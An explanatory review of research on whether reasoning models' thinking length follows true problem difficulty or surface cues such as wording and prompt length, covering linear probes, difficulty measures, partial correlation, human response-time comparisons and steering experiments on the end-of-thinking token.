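# What sets how long reasoning models think: true difficulty or surface cues

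## Thinking length, difficulty and surface cues

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular, and DeepSeek-R1 is a widely studied open example. The chain of thought may be a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) long on one question and more than twenty thousand on another. Its length largely determines how much an answer costs and how long the user waits for it.

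The usual explanation for why reasoning length varies is that harder problems take more work. But hard problems also tend to be longer and contain more mathematical notation. A model could therefore write more because the problem needs it, or because training has tied long reasoning to that kind of wording. On most questions, both would lead to similar lengths. Telling them apart requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on wording, and such a measure is hard to get.

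### How thinking ends

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and appends it to the text. A reasoning model works the same way, but special tokens mark where its thinking starts and ends. Once the model generates the end-of-thinking token, it stops reasoning and begins its answer (Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2025, *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*). Thinking length is the number of tokens between the two markers.

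Thinking length therefore depends on a random draw that the model repeats at every step. Suppose the end-of-thinking token had the same probability p each time. The expected thinking length would be (1 − p)/p, which is 999 tokens for p = 0.001 and 1,999 tokens for p = 0.0005. In a real model, p changes with everything written so far, but the example shows how a tiny change in one token's probability can double the length. It also shows why the same model writes different amounts on the same question from one run to the next. Researchers usually average over several runs for this reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) used five per problem.

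Software can also easily change when a model stops thinking. In budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, software replaces the end-of-thinking token with the word "Wait" to keep the model thinking, or inserts that token to cut thinking short. Ringel and colleagues allowed up to three replacements per question on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.1% on grade-school word problems and stayed near 24% on a much harder competition, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. So the point where a model stops by itself doesn't simply reflect how much thinking the problem requires, and thinking longer doesn't reliably improve the answer.

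### Hidden states and linear probes

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds at a given layer and token position and uses to compute what comes next. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model with 28 layers, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's hidden states. A regression probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, then sums the products and adds a constant: ŷ = w · h + b. Researchers choose the weights that minimize squared error on questions where they already know the value. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a regression probe to predict people's difficulty ratings for questions.

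As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and a probe that predicts thinking length has weights 300 and −100 and a constant of 200. A question with hidden state (2, 1) gets a prediction of 600 − 100 + 200 = 700 tokens, and one with hidden state (5, 1) gets 1,600. If the model writes 750 and 1,500 tokens, the predictions are fairly accurate.

This toy probe is a length probe, which predicts thinking length from the question's hidden states before the model has written any thinking. A difficulty probe has the same form but predicts a measure of difficulty. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, built a length probe on the hidden state at the token that opens the thinking. A regression with thousands of weights can easily fit noise, so they used Lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute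 weights, and tested the probe on a held-out tenth of the questions.

A probe that predicts well on such held-out questions shows that the hidden states contain the information in linear form. It doesn't show that the model uses this information. It also doesn't show what the information is about, since a probe could predict difficulty quite well from notation or prompt length.

### Measures of difficulty

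True difficulty is how hard a problem is, measured independently of its wording. There are several possible measures, but none is perfect.

Human ratings are the most familiar measure of difficulty. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, sorts its questions into five levels, and the programming site Codeforces rates problems from contest results. Another measure is pass rate, the share of a model's repeated attempts at a problem that are correct. A pass rate applies to one model under one setting, and it is coarse when attempts are few. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 attempts per question for small models but only five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, whose pass rate on a question can therefore take only six values.

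Item response theory, a method from educational testing, fits the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, which Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) use in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to about 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and falls to about 12% when it is two units below. The test-takers may be people or models, so the scores may measure difficulty for one or the other. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) uses Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection in which the difficulty scores for the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) come from students and those for the GSM8K word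 problems come from language models.

Another measure of difficulty is the number of operations a known algorithm needs. This count depends on the algorithm but not on the test-taker. Measures of difficulty can disagree about the same question, such as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Adding the numbers in order takes 99 additions, whereas the formula 100 × (100 + 1) / 2 takes three operations. A ten-year-old who has never met the formula will find the question hard, but a language model whose training data repeat this question many times would probably answer it correctly every time.

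Measured data show the same kind of disagreement. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted Rasch scores to the answers of 32 models on 1,500 problems and compared them with the problems' existing labels. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, was 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with MATH levels, and 0.56 with the number of clauses in Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether a set of logical clauses can all be true at once. The researchers had expected only moderate agreement because contest ratings depend on who enters the contest, MATH's five levels are a coarse scale, and a clause count describes a puzzle's structure, not the number of steps needed to solve it. Pass rates and Rasch scores are also less informative at the extremes. For 43 of the 500 programming problems, no model found a solution in any run, so the answers cannot be used to rank those 43 against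 each other.

The gap between difficulty for humans and difficulty for models seems to grow as models reason more. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, the correlation between students' difficulty scores and a probe's predictions of difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

Difficulty scores based on answers can also reflect errors in the answer key. In the GSM8K data of Cui and colleagues, a judging model flagged the reference answers to about 1% of the test questions as faulty, and these questions scored roughly 3.7 units harder than the rest. A gap of that size lowers a test-taker's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 2%. A model that thinks briefly about such a question and answers it sensibly has not underestimated its difficulty.

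### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of the prompt that can change without changing the problem. "What is half of eighteen?" and "Evaluate 18/2" are the same problem in different notation. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather changes the prompt's length, and adding that the question comes from an olympiad changes its framing.

In ordinary question sets, these cues correlate with difficulty. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, ran five models on 607 new mathematics problems and found a rank correlation of 0.28 between a problem's word count and the share of attempts that failed. The length of the expert's written solution, which the models never saw, correlated with failure at 0.32. Cabrera et al. treat both figures as descriptive and warn that length may confound evaluations. The experts had discarded or revised problems that strong models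 solved in screening, so the set has few easy problems and probably understates the link.

On the AMC problems, vocabulary predicts student difficulty far better than length does. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.15 using word count alone, and 0.72 to 0.74 using a regression on which words appear, weighted by how rare they are. Not all of that accuracy can be put down to surface cues, because a word such as "polynomial" often names the mathematics itself, and removing it would change the problem. Cui and colleagues had a language model propose and test explanations for why some questions are harder, and found mostly demands on the solver, such as carrying intermediate results through several steps. But a question with several steps usually takes more words to state, so even a real cause of difficulty can be correlated with length.

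Wording can also make a problem harder. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) lists word count and the number of mathematical symbols among the features used to predict difficulty. It cites work by Hickendorff in which linguistic factors affected students' mathematics results even after controls for mathematical complexity. If rewording a problem lowers a model's pass rate, longer thinking on the new version may be a reasonable response to the added difficulty for that model. An experiment on surface cues therefore needs to check the pass rate before and after the change.

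### Separating the two with partial correlation

Where nobody has rewritten the questions, statistics can do part of the job. Partial correlation is the correlation of two quantities after the part that a third predicts has been removed from both. With L for thinking length, D for difficulty and S for a surface feature such as word count, the formula is

r(LD.S) = (r(LD) − r(LS) r(DS)) / sqrt((1 − r(LS)²)(1 − r(DS)²)).

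The product r(LS) r(DS) is the correlation between length and difficulty that would arise if the surface feature alone connected them. With the invented values r(LD) = 0.6, r(LS) = 0.5 and r(DS) = 0.7, the numerator is 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 and the denominator is the square root of 0.75 × 0.51, or about 0.62, so the partial correlation is about 0.40. Difficulty still goes with longer thinking among questions of similar wording, though less strongly than in the raw correlation of 0.6. If the raw correlation were 0.35, the partial correlation would be zero. Swapping the roles of D and S gives a partial correlation of about 0.14 between length and the surface feature with difficulty held fixed.

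Such a correction can reverse a conclusion. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how directly a model's hidden states travel from the start of its reasoning to the end. On programming problems, harder problems tended to have less direct paths, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness across six reasoning models. After they removed the part of directness that generation length predicts, the median correlation was +0.41. But the size of the correction depended on the curve they fitted, and with one alternative curve, the ranking of the models was unrelated to the original ranking. The formula above has the same weakness, because it removes only a straight-line relation.

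Word count is exact, but a pass rate from five attempts is only a rough measure of difficulty, so in a partial correlation some of difficulty's effect also shows up as an effect of word count. A partial correlation that favours surface cues is therefore weaker evidence than it looks unless the study measured difficulty well.

Matching problems by statement length avoids having to choose a curve. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares five collections of mathematics problems, using 86 from each and matching the lengths of their statements in 25-token bands. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still wrote 16.6 times as much on the research-level problems as on NuminaMath, an easier collection. Statement length therefore cannot explain the difference, but notation or vocabulary might. The paper also uses the longer output as evidence that its problems are hard, so the comparison is not an independent test of whether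 output length follows difficulty.

### Three ways for length to part from difficulty

When a model writes two thousand tokens on a question that needs fifty, the excess has at least three possible sources.

A misestimate occurs when the model's initial signal of how much effort a problem needs is wrong. For example, formal notation might push the hidden states of an easy question towards those of hard ones. A length floor is a minimum amount of thinking that training makes habitual for any question, and it could by itself explain some of the reasoning that models write on "2 plus 3". A stopping failure occurs when the model has what it needs to stop but keeps thinking. It may have already reached the right answer, or it may have noted that a missing-premise question cannot be settled. Such a question lacks a fact needed for a unique answer, as with a bare "What is the value of a?".

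A length probe gives different readings in the three cases. The invented numbers below are for an easy question that needs about 50 tokens.

| Source of the excess | Length probe predicts | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Misestimate | about 2,000 tokens | about 2,000 tokens |
| Length floor | about 300 tokens, as for other easy questions | about 300 tokens |
| Stopping failure | about 100 tokens | about 2,000 tokens |

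These predictions hold only if the probe learned from ordinary questions. A probe learns whatever predicts length in its training data. If those data include many questions on which the model regularly fails to stop, the probe will predict long thinking for them, and a stopping failure will look like a misestimate. These causes can also combine, for instance when a model overestimates how much thinking a question needs and then thinks for even longer.

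*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines the difficulty of a problem for a given model as the shortest stretch of its reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. Any reasoning after that is surplus. This gives a clean measure of how much of the written reasoning was unnecessary, but the amount doesn't identify the cause, because all three sources produce surplus.

Interventions can be ambiguous in the same way. Sheng and colleagues shifted hidden states to make the end-of-thinking token more likely. This shortened reasoning on the easiest MATH problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, without reducing accuracy. They suggest that models wrongly allocate effort to easy tasks. But a length floor, a minimum amount of thinking however easy the question, would give the same result, since the shift shortens thinking whatever made it long. A better test is to compare equally easy questions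 with different wording. The length probe's prediction should change with the wording if surface cues make the model misjudge difficulty, but stay about the same if there is a floor.

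## How closely thinking length follows measured difficulty

Whether thinking length follows difficulty depends on what researchers compare. They can compare lengths across repeated attempts at one problem, lengths across problems within one task, or average lengths across tasks such as arithmetic and grid puzzles. A strong link at one of these levels doesn't imply a link at the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 to 200 tokens on every sum and 10,000 to 12,000 on every grid puzzle. Its average lengths would rank the two tasks correctly by difficulty even if, within each task, it wrote most on the easiest problems. When a model attempts the same problem repeatedly, the difficulty and wording stay fixed, so any variation in length comes from random sampling and its effect on the reasoning.

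### Human response times

Another measure of difficulty is how long people take to answer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared this time with the length of a model's reasoning on the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the published study covered seven types of problem, and models wrote most on the types that took people longest. Arithmetic took the least time and reasoning, and the most went to ARC, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

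*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's correlations for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.97 across tasks and 0.57 on average within a task. The 0.97 is based on only seven averages, and the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, including prompt length. A sum fits on one line, while an ARC problem takes several grids to state. A model that wrote more after longer prompts might produce a similar correlation.

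Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two sizes of GPT-OSS on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC, and found a correlation across tasks of about 0.89. The correlation barely changed when they raised the reasoning setting from low to high. But the setting also barely changed thinking length, least of all on arithmetic, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when a model thinks longer.

Problems within one task share a format, so a correlation within a task is better evidence that length follows difficulty than a correlation across tasks. For some tasks it is fairly low. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites de Varda and colleagues' values of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning, which involves combining statements about how things compare. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*,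 reanalysed the released data and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models on 400 ARC problems. ARC's within-task correlation is therefore among the weaker ones, even though ARC stands out most in the comparison across tasks.

Critics have also questioned what the correlations mean. Hu and Wang describe a reply in which Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote long reasoning even for "2 + 2 = ?" and concluded that length may reflect learned templates of verbosity. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour in people and models doesn't show that they reason by the same mechanism. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were defending an empirical regularity, not a claim about shared algorithms. The template objection matters more than the mechanism objection for explaining what thinking length follows, because a template could respond to how a question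 looks.

Hu and Wang tested the template idea on arithmetic. They compared easier and harder versions of problems along four dimensions: addition or subtraction, with or without a carry, two or three numbers, and one or two digits. They tested two models at three reasoning settings, with problems written in digits and in words. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

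Most of these changes also alter the prompt. The number of operands had a large and reliable effect, but a third number also makes the question longer. A carry needn't change the wording, since 27 + 45 requires one and 23 + 45 doesn't, but the evidence that carries affect thinking length is weaker. In problems written in digits, the effect was significant for the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, but not when the researchers pooled the two models (p of about 0.08). The larger model's result is still hard to explain by notation or length, provided that the sums with and without a carry had equally long numbers.

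### Why prompt length needs a control

People must read a question before answering it, so their response times depend partly on its length. A model writes no tokens while it reads, but it may restate the question or go through it sentence by sentence, which takes more text when the question is longer. Human response times and model thinking length could therefore rise together even if neither depended on difficulty.

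Arthur's experiment tested abductive reasoning, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each item gives two observations and two possible explanations. In one item, the observations are that Alec works at a renaissance fair and that the performers have to make something look like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the worse one is that he jumped up in front of everyone. The study used 160 items and 120 people, each of whom answered 40 of them.

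Item length and human response time correlated at 0.669. If thinking length correlated with item length at, say, 0.5, prompt length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between thinking length and human time. Arthur therefore controlled for prompt length using partial correlations on log-transformed values.

All seven reasoning models still showed a positive partial correlation: 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.41 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.36 for Qwen3-235B, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.30 for Kimi-K2, 0.26 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.23 for Qwen3-32B. These figures come from a single run per item, and chance variation between runs lowers them. When Arthur averaged 25 runs at the temperature the developers recommend, the value for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.41 to 0.55. After allowing for noise in the human times as well, Arthur estimates that the best model accounts for about 35% of the variation in human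 time that any predictor could explain.

This is the clearest evidence among the response-time studies that thinking length follows difficulty within a task. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step, and the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. Some of the tracking may therefore come from ordinary text generation rather than training to reason at length.

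Prompt length is also only one surface cue. Arthur argues that abductive items offer few others, because nothing in their form marks them as hard, whereas a syllogism with "some A are not B" looks harder than one with "all A are B". That makes a shortcut based only on form less likely. But rare words or odd situations could still slow people down and lengthen a model's reasoning. Correcting for length could also remove some real difficulty, if longer stories are harder because they contain more to reconcile.

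In the same experiment, people were 82.5% accurate on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% accurate on those it got wrong, which is some reason to use human difficulty as a stand-in for model difficulty on these items. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the answer key may be doubtful for a few items.

### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Researchers can set the difficulty of puzzles in advance. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels, from trivial to hard for humans. The table shows the average number of tokens per completion, with accuracy in brackets.

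| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,154 (83.8%) | 10,180 (69.5%) | 17,274 (58.1%) | 19,862 (5.7%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 10,257 (69.5%) | 19,033 (44.8%) | 23,104 (21.0%) | 23,609 (0.0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 (77.1%) | 20,633 (53.3%) | 27,038 (44.8%) | 36,787 (0.0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 (77.1%) | 29,714 (56.2%) | 43,751 (41.0%) | 61,307 (1.0%) |

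Every model wrote more at each higher level, but for some the growth slowed at the top. Between the last two levels, Qwen3's output grew by only 2% and GPT-5's by 15%, while accuracy fell to almost zero. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 wrote about 36% and 40% more. A limit on output length would flatten the curve just as a failure to register the extra difficulty would.

The puzzles' rules stay the same across levels, which eliminates many differences in vocabulary. But the levels correspond to puzzle size, and a larger grid takes more text to describe and fill in. Stating the full solution of a nine-by-nine Sudoku takes 81 entries. The table therefore supports a link between thinking length and difficulty level within a family of puzzles, but it can't separate that link from the effect of prompt length.

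*SCoRE* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a program to build commonsense questions from facts and logical rules. The questions required reasoning chains of 2 to 11 steps, and a formula assigned each one a difficulty level. Difficulty correlated more strongly with output length in reasoning models than in standard models. But questions with more steps usually require more stated facts, so prompt length could again explain part of the result.

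### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, for example by adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi. Thinking length rose with puzzle size at first, but began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of their token budget left. Berdoz and colleagues describe this drop as counterintuitive, and their own averages don't show it. But their four difficulty levels are coarse, and an average over 21 kinds of puzzle could hide a drop in a few of them.

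Published replies disputed the collapse. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the Tower of Hanoi task required models to list every move. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767, and the longest lists exceed the models' output limits. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later tested only solvable crossings and let models give the Hanoi moves in stages, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs but still struggled with towers of about eight discs.

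These replies are more relevant to accuracy than to thinking length. An output limit can't have cut the thinking short if the models stopped well before reaching it. But the models could have stopped early because they correctly estimated that a solution of 30,000 moves was too long to write out. The number of moves is also an odd measure of difficulty here, since the same short recursive rule solves a tower of any height.

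### Pass rates and the hardest questions

Ordinary mathematics questions show a related pattern. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They counted a question as easy for a model that solved it all ten times and hard for one that failed all ten. On MATH, longer average output correlated with lower accuracy, at −0.72 for the distilled model and −0.68 for DeepScaler. On the GSM8K word problems, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.53.

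To test whether small differences in difficulty affect thinking length, Su and colleagues compared questions that both models always solved with questions that only one always solved. A question that the other model sometimes fails is probably a little harder, even for a model that always solves it. On MATH, DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions both always solved and 2,833 on those only it always solved. The distilled model's average rose from 2,323 to 3,126 in the same comparison. On GSM8K, DeepScaler again wrote more on the questions only it always solved, but the distilled model showed no significant difference.

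Length did not keep rising with difficulty on the hardest questions. On MATH, both models wrote less on questions that neither ever solved than on questions that DeepScaler solved at least once and the distilled model never did. DeepScaler averaged 5,846 tokens on the first group and 6,646 on the second, while the distilled model averaged 6,500 and 7,387. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, responses were longest at an intermediate pass rate and shorter on questions with no correct attempt. Su and colleagues call this underthinking, and suggest that the models either fail to recognise the extra difficulty or lack the knowledge to respond to it.

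Other explanations are possible. The researchers stopped every attempt at about 8,000 tokens. Average lengths were 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, so many attempts probably reached that limit. The limit hides any further growth in length and turns some long attempts into failures, because an attempt cut off before giving an answer counts as wrong. The limit can't explain everything, since lengths on the unsolved questions varied widely and some were short. A few of those short outputs may come from questions with faulty answer keys, like those Cui and colleagues found in GSM8K.

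How closely thinking length follows difficulty also depends on the model. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models distilled from stronger reasoning models matched human response times less well than their teachers did, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.64. A small distilled model may therefore adjust its thinking length to difficulty less well than a large one. Su and colleagues' results suggest that, within a task, models think longer on harder problems, but that this link weakens or reverses on questions beyond a model's ability. They did not control for wording, so the increase in length on moderately harder questions could partly reflect longer or more technical prompts.

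### Repeated attempts at one problem

All of one model's attempts at a question start from the same hidden states, so a length probe predicts the same length for all of them. Comparing the attempts shows how much of the length depends on what happens after thinking begins and whether longer attempts succeed more often, but not whether the model's initial estimate follows difficulty or surface cues.

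Su and colleagues ranked two models' ten attempts at each question by length and found that accuracy was highest among the shorter ones. On MATH, the shortest attempts did best for DeepScaler and the second shortest for the distilled model. On GSM8K, the second and fourth shortest did best, respectively. In every combination of model and dataset, the shortest attempt was correct for more than 60% of questions.

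Su and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning introduces mistakes. Mistakes could also lengthen the reasoning, since an attempt that has gone wrong may take longer to reach any answer. Ringel and colleagues found that forcing extra thinking slightly raised accuracy on grade-school problems, which is evidence against the idea that more tokens do harm by themselves.

The effect also depends on whether the model can solve the problem. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sorted questions by pass rate for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They then compared each attempt's length with the average length of correct attempts at the same question. On questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near that average and fell for much shorter or longer attempts. Length made little difference on the easier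 questions, which the model usually solved, or the hardest ones, which it usually failed. If this holds, spending more tokens on the hardest questions wouldn't help much, even for a model that judged difficulty perfectly.

In Wang's reanalysis, human attempts that solved an ARC problem lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same problem, whereas the reasoning models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. Estimates for intuitive reasoning showed a difference in the same direction. For relational reasoning, the result depended on how Wang fitted the data, and each model had made only five to eight errors.

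Wang's data contain one attempt per model on each problem, so this comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by one model. The same result could arise if a weaker model wrote at length on a problem it couldn't solve while a stronger one solved it quickly. Even among outputs of similar length, failed attempts at ARC problems contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "actually", and failed attempts at relational problems repeated more of their own phrases.

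## The length estimate present before thinking begins

The hidden states present before a reasoning model begins thinking already predict much of how long it will think. Sheng and colleagues supply the main evidence, which they interpret as planning. They propose that the model estimates how much reasoning a question needs and holds the estimate as a shift along one direction in its hidden states, which then affects when the thinking ends. Separate experiments support the parts of this account, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

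### Predicting length from the question

Sheng and colleagues trained a separate length probe for each layer on questions from MATH and tested the probes on held-out MATH questions. The hidden state at the token that opens the thinking can reflect only the question and a fixed instruction to reason step by step.

They did this for distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Correlations between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 across model sizes, and later layers gave better predictions. The correlation was 0.84 in the example they highlight, so the predictions account for about 71% of the variation in length. A distilled model built on Llama, a different base model, gave about the same value. These correlations are strong given that random sampling makes length vary even between attempts at the same question.

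The appendices contain no control for prompt length, subject or notation. MATH covers seven subjects, and if problems in one subject usually take longer than problems in another, a probe could predict length fairly well from the subject alone. The researchers also didn't train a probe on shuffled lengths, but testing on held-out questions already guards against overfitting. It doesn't guard against surface cues, because a cue that predicts length in one part of MATH will usually predict it in the rest.

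Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, made the missing comparison between a hidden-state probe and a text-only baseline for an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, guessing the median response length every time gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A probe on the last hidden state of the prompt reduced the error to 42.3 tokens. A regression that used only the prompt's length and words reduced it to 50.5, which is half the probe's improvement.

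Even a predictor that made perfect use of the prompt would make some errors, because answers to the same question vary in length. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers per question, the median length of nine differed from the length of the tenth by 34.8 tokens on average. A predictor could realistically improve on the constant guess by roughly 24 tokens. The probe improved on it by about 16 tokens and the surface features by about 8.

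The result shows that a length probe can get a good deal of its accuracy from features that a simple regression finds in the prompt. The part that surface features can't match isn't necessarily difficulty, because hidden states also hold information about word order and phrasing, which a list of words leaves out. The surface half isn't purely superficial either, since words can name the mathematics a problem needs. These answers averaged only about 227 tokens, so the proportions may differ for a reasoning model that writes thousands.

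### A direction from easy to hard questions

Sheng and colleagues next looked for the form the estimate takes. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all questions at each MATH level and subtracted the level 1 average from the others:

r(i) = (mean hidden state at level i) − (mean hidden state at level 1), for i = 2, 3, 4, 5.

This difference-in-means method gives four vectors per layer. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their length. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles. In an invented example, if the averages are (1, 1) at level 1, (2, 3) at level 2 and (4, 7) at level 5, subtracting the level 1 average from the other two gives (1, 2) and (3, 6). These vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, and the second is three times as long as the first.

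The real vectors looked much like this, with cosine similarities of around 0.99 at the layer where they agreed best. Their lengths, or norms, grew with the difficulty level, roughly in proportion to the average number of extra tokens the model wrote at that level. Agreement was a little weaker in the distilled Llama model, where the level 5 vector had similarities of 0.90 to 0.94 with the other three at one late layer.

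Some of this agreement comes from the method, because all four vectors are differences from the same level 1 average. If the five averages differed only by independent noise of equal size, the cosine similarities would still be about 0.5. The observed similarities are far higher, so hidden states shift along nearly one line as the level rises.

The line could represent many things, though. If each step up in level moved the average hidden state by (0, 1) because the problems are harder and by (1, 0) because they contain more notation, the four vectors would be (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). They would have perfect cosine similarity and steadily growing norms, but there would be no way to separate difficulty from notation. Subject and prompt length could contribute in the same way, as could any feature that changes fairly steadily with the human ratings. Every vector comes from MATH, so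 there is no second dataset with the opposite trend to cancel such a feature out.

The vectors also come from difficulty labels, not from thinking lengths. To connect the two, Sheng and colleagues applied the length probe to the vectors and found that most of the predictions were positive. This adds little, because for a linear probe with weights w, the product w · r(i) equals the average prediction at level i minus the average at level 1. The models write more at higher levels and the probe predicts length well, so that difference should be positive anyway. Their formula also adds the probe's constant, which cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another and could make some results positive by itself. A more informative vector would contrast questions that lead to long thinking with questions at the same difficulty level that lead to short thinking.

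### Adding and subtracting the direction

A direction can predict length without affecting it. To test for an effect, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors and added the result, multiplied by λ, to the model's hidden states as it wrote. A negative λ subtracts the vector. The table shows thinking length, with accuracy in brackets, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

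| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 5,251 (22.3%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 3,910 (23.2%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17.4%) | 1,613 (19.1%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 6,810 (59.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,368 (59.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 8,763 (60.2%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

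In three of these models, subtracting the vector shortened thinking and adding it lengthened thinking. The vector came from mathematics problems but also changed thinking length on science questions, which suggests that its effect isn't specific to one dataset. On mathematics, the text after the end-of-thinking token stayed roughly the same length, so the vector didn't simply make the models terser.

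The 14B model is an exception. Adding the vector shortened its thinking on GPQA and on coding tasks. Both addition and subtraction therefore shortened its thinking, as a general disturbance might. Strong subtraction also clearly damaged other models. The 7B model's accuracy at λ = −0.2 was far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Sheng and colleagues didn't test a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much any vector of that size changes thinking length.

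A larger weakness of this experiment as evidence for planning is that the researchers applied the vector at every layer and position, so it acted throughout the thinking as well as on the state before it. The results show that the direction can change length while the model writes, but not that the value present at the start determines what follows. A direct test would change the hidden state only at the token that opens the thinking.

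Merzouk and colleagues draw the same distinction. By adding or subtracting their probe's direction, they changed the chat model's average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. They conclude that the direction can control length, but not that the model uses it when nobody intervenes. Showing that it does would require removing the natural signal along the direction and checking whether length still varies as before.

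### The end-of-thinking token

Sheng and colleagues traced part of the effect to the end-of-thinking token. Subtracting the vector raised this token's logit, and adding the vector lowered it. This logit changed much more than those of randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole text. When the end-of-thinking token's probability is low, lowering its logit by about 0.7 at every step is enough to halve that probability and so roughly double the expected thinking length.

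To test whether changing this logit alone would have the same effect, the researchers multiplied it by a fixed factor on MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH. Multiplying by 2 cut the 7B model's thinking from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but its answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. The model seems to have moved its reasoning into the answer. Multiplying by 0.8 reduced every model's accuracy to almost zero, and most models wrote more than 11,000 thinking tokens. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the changed logit is a result of planning rather than its cause.

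Multiplication, however, imitates the vector's effect poorly. It lowers a logit of 20 to 16, which divides the token's odds by about 55, but it lowers a logit of 1 only to 0.8. The largest changes therefore come at the steps where the model was about to stop. Adding the same small amount at every step would be a fairer comparison, and it might shorten thinking without moving the reasoning into the answer.

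### Questions with decoy material

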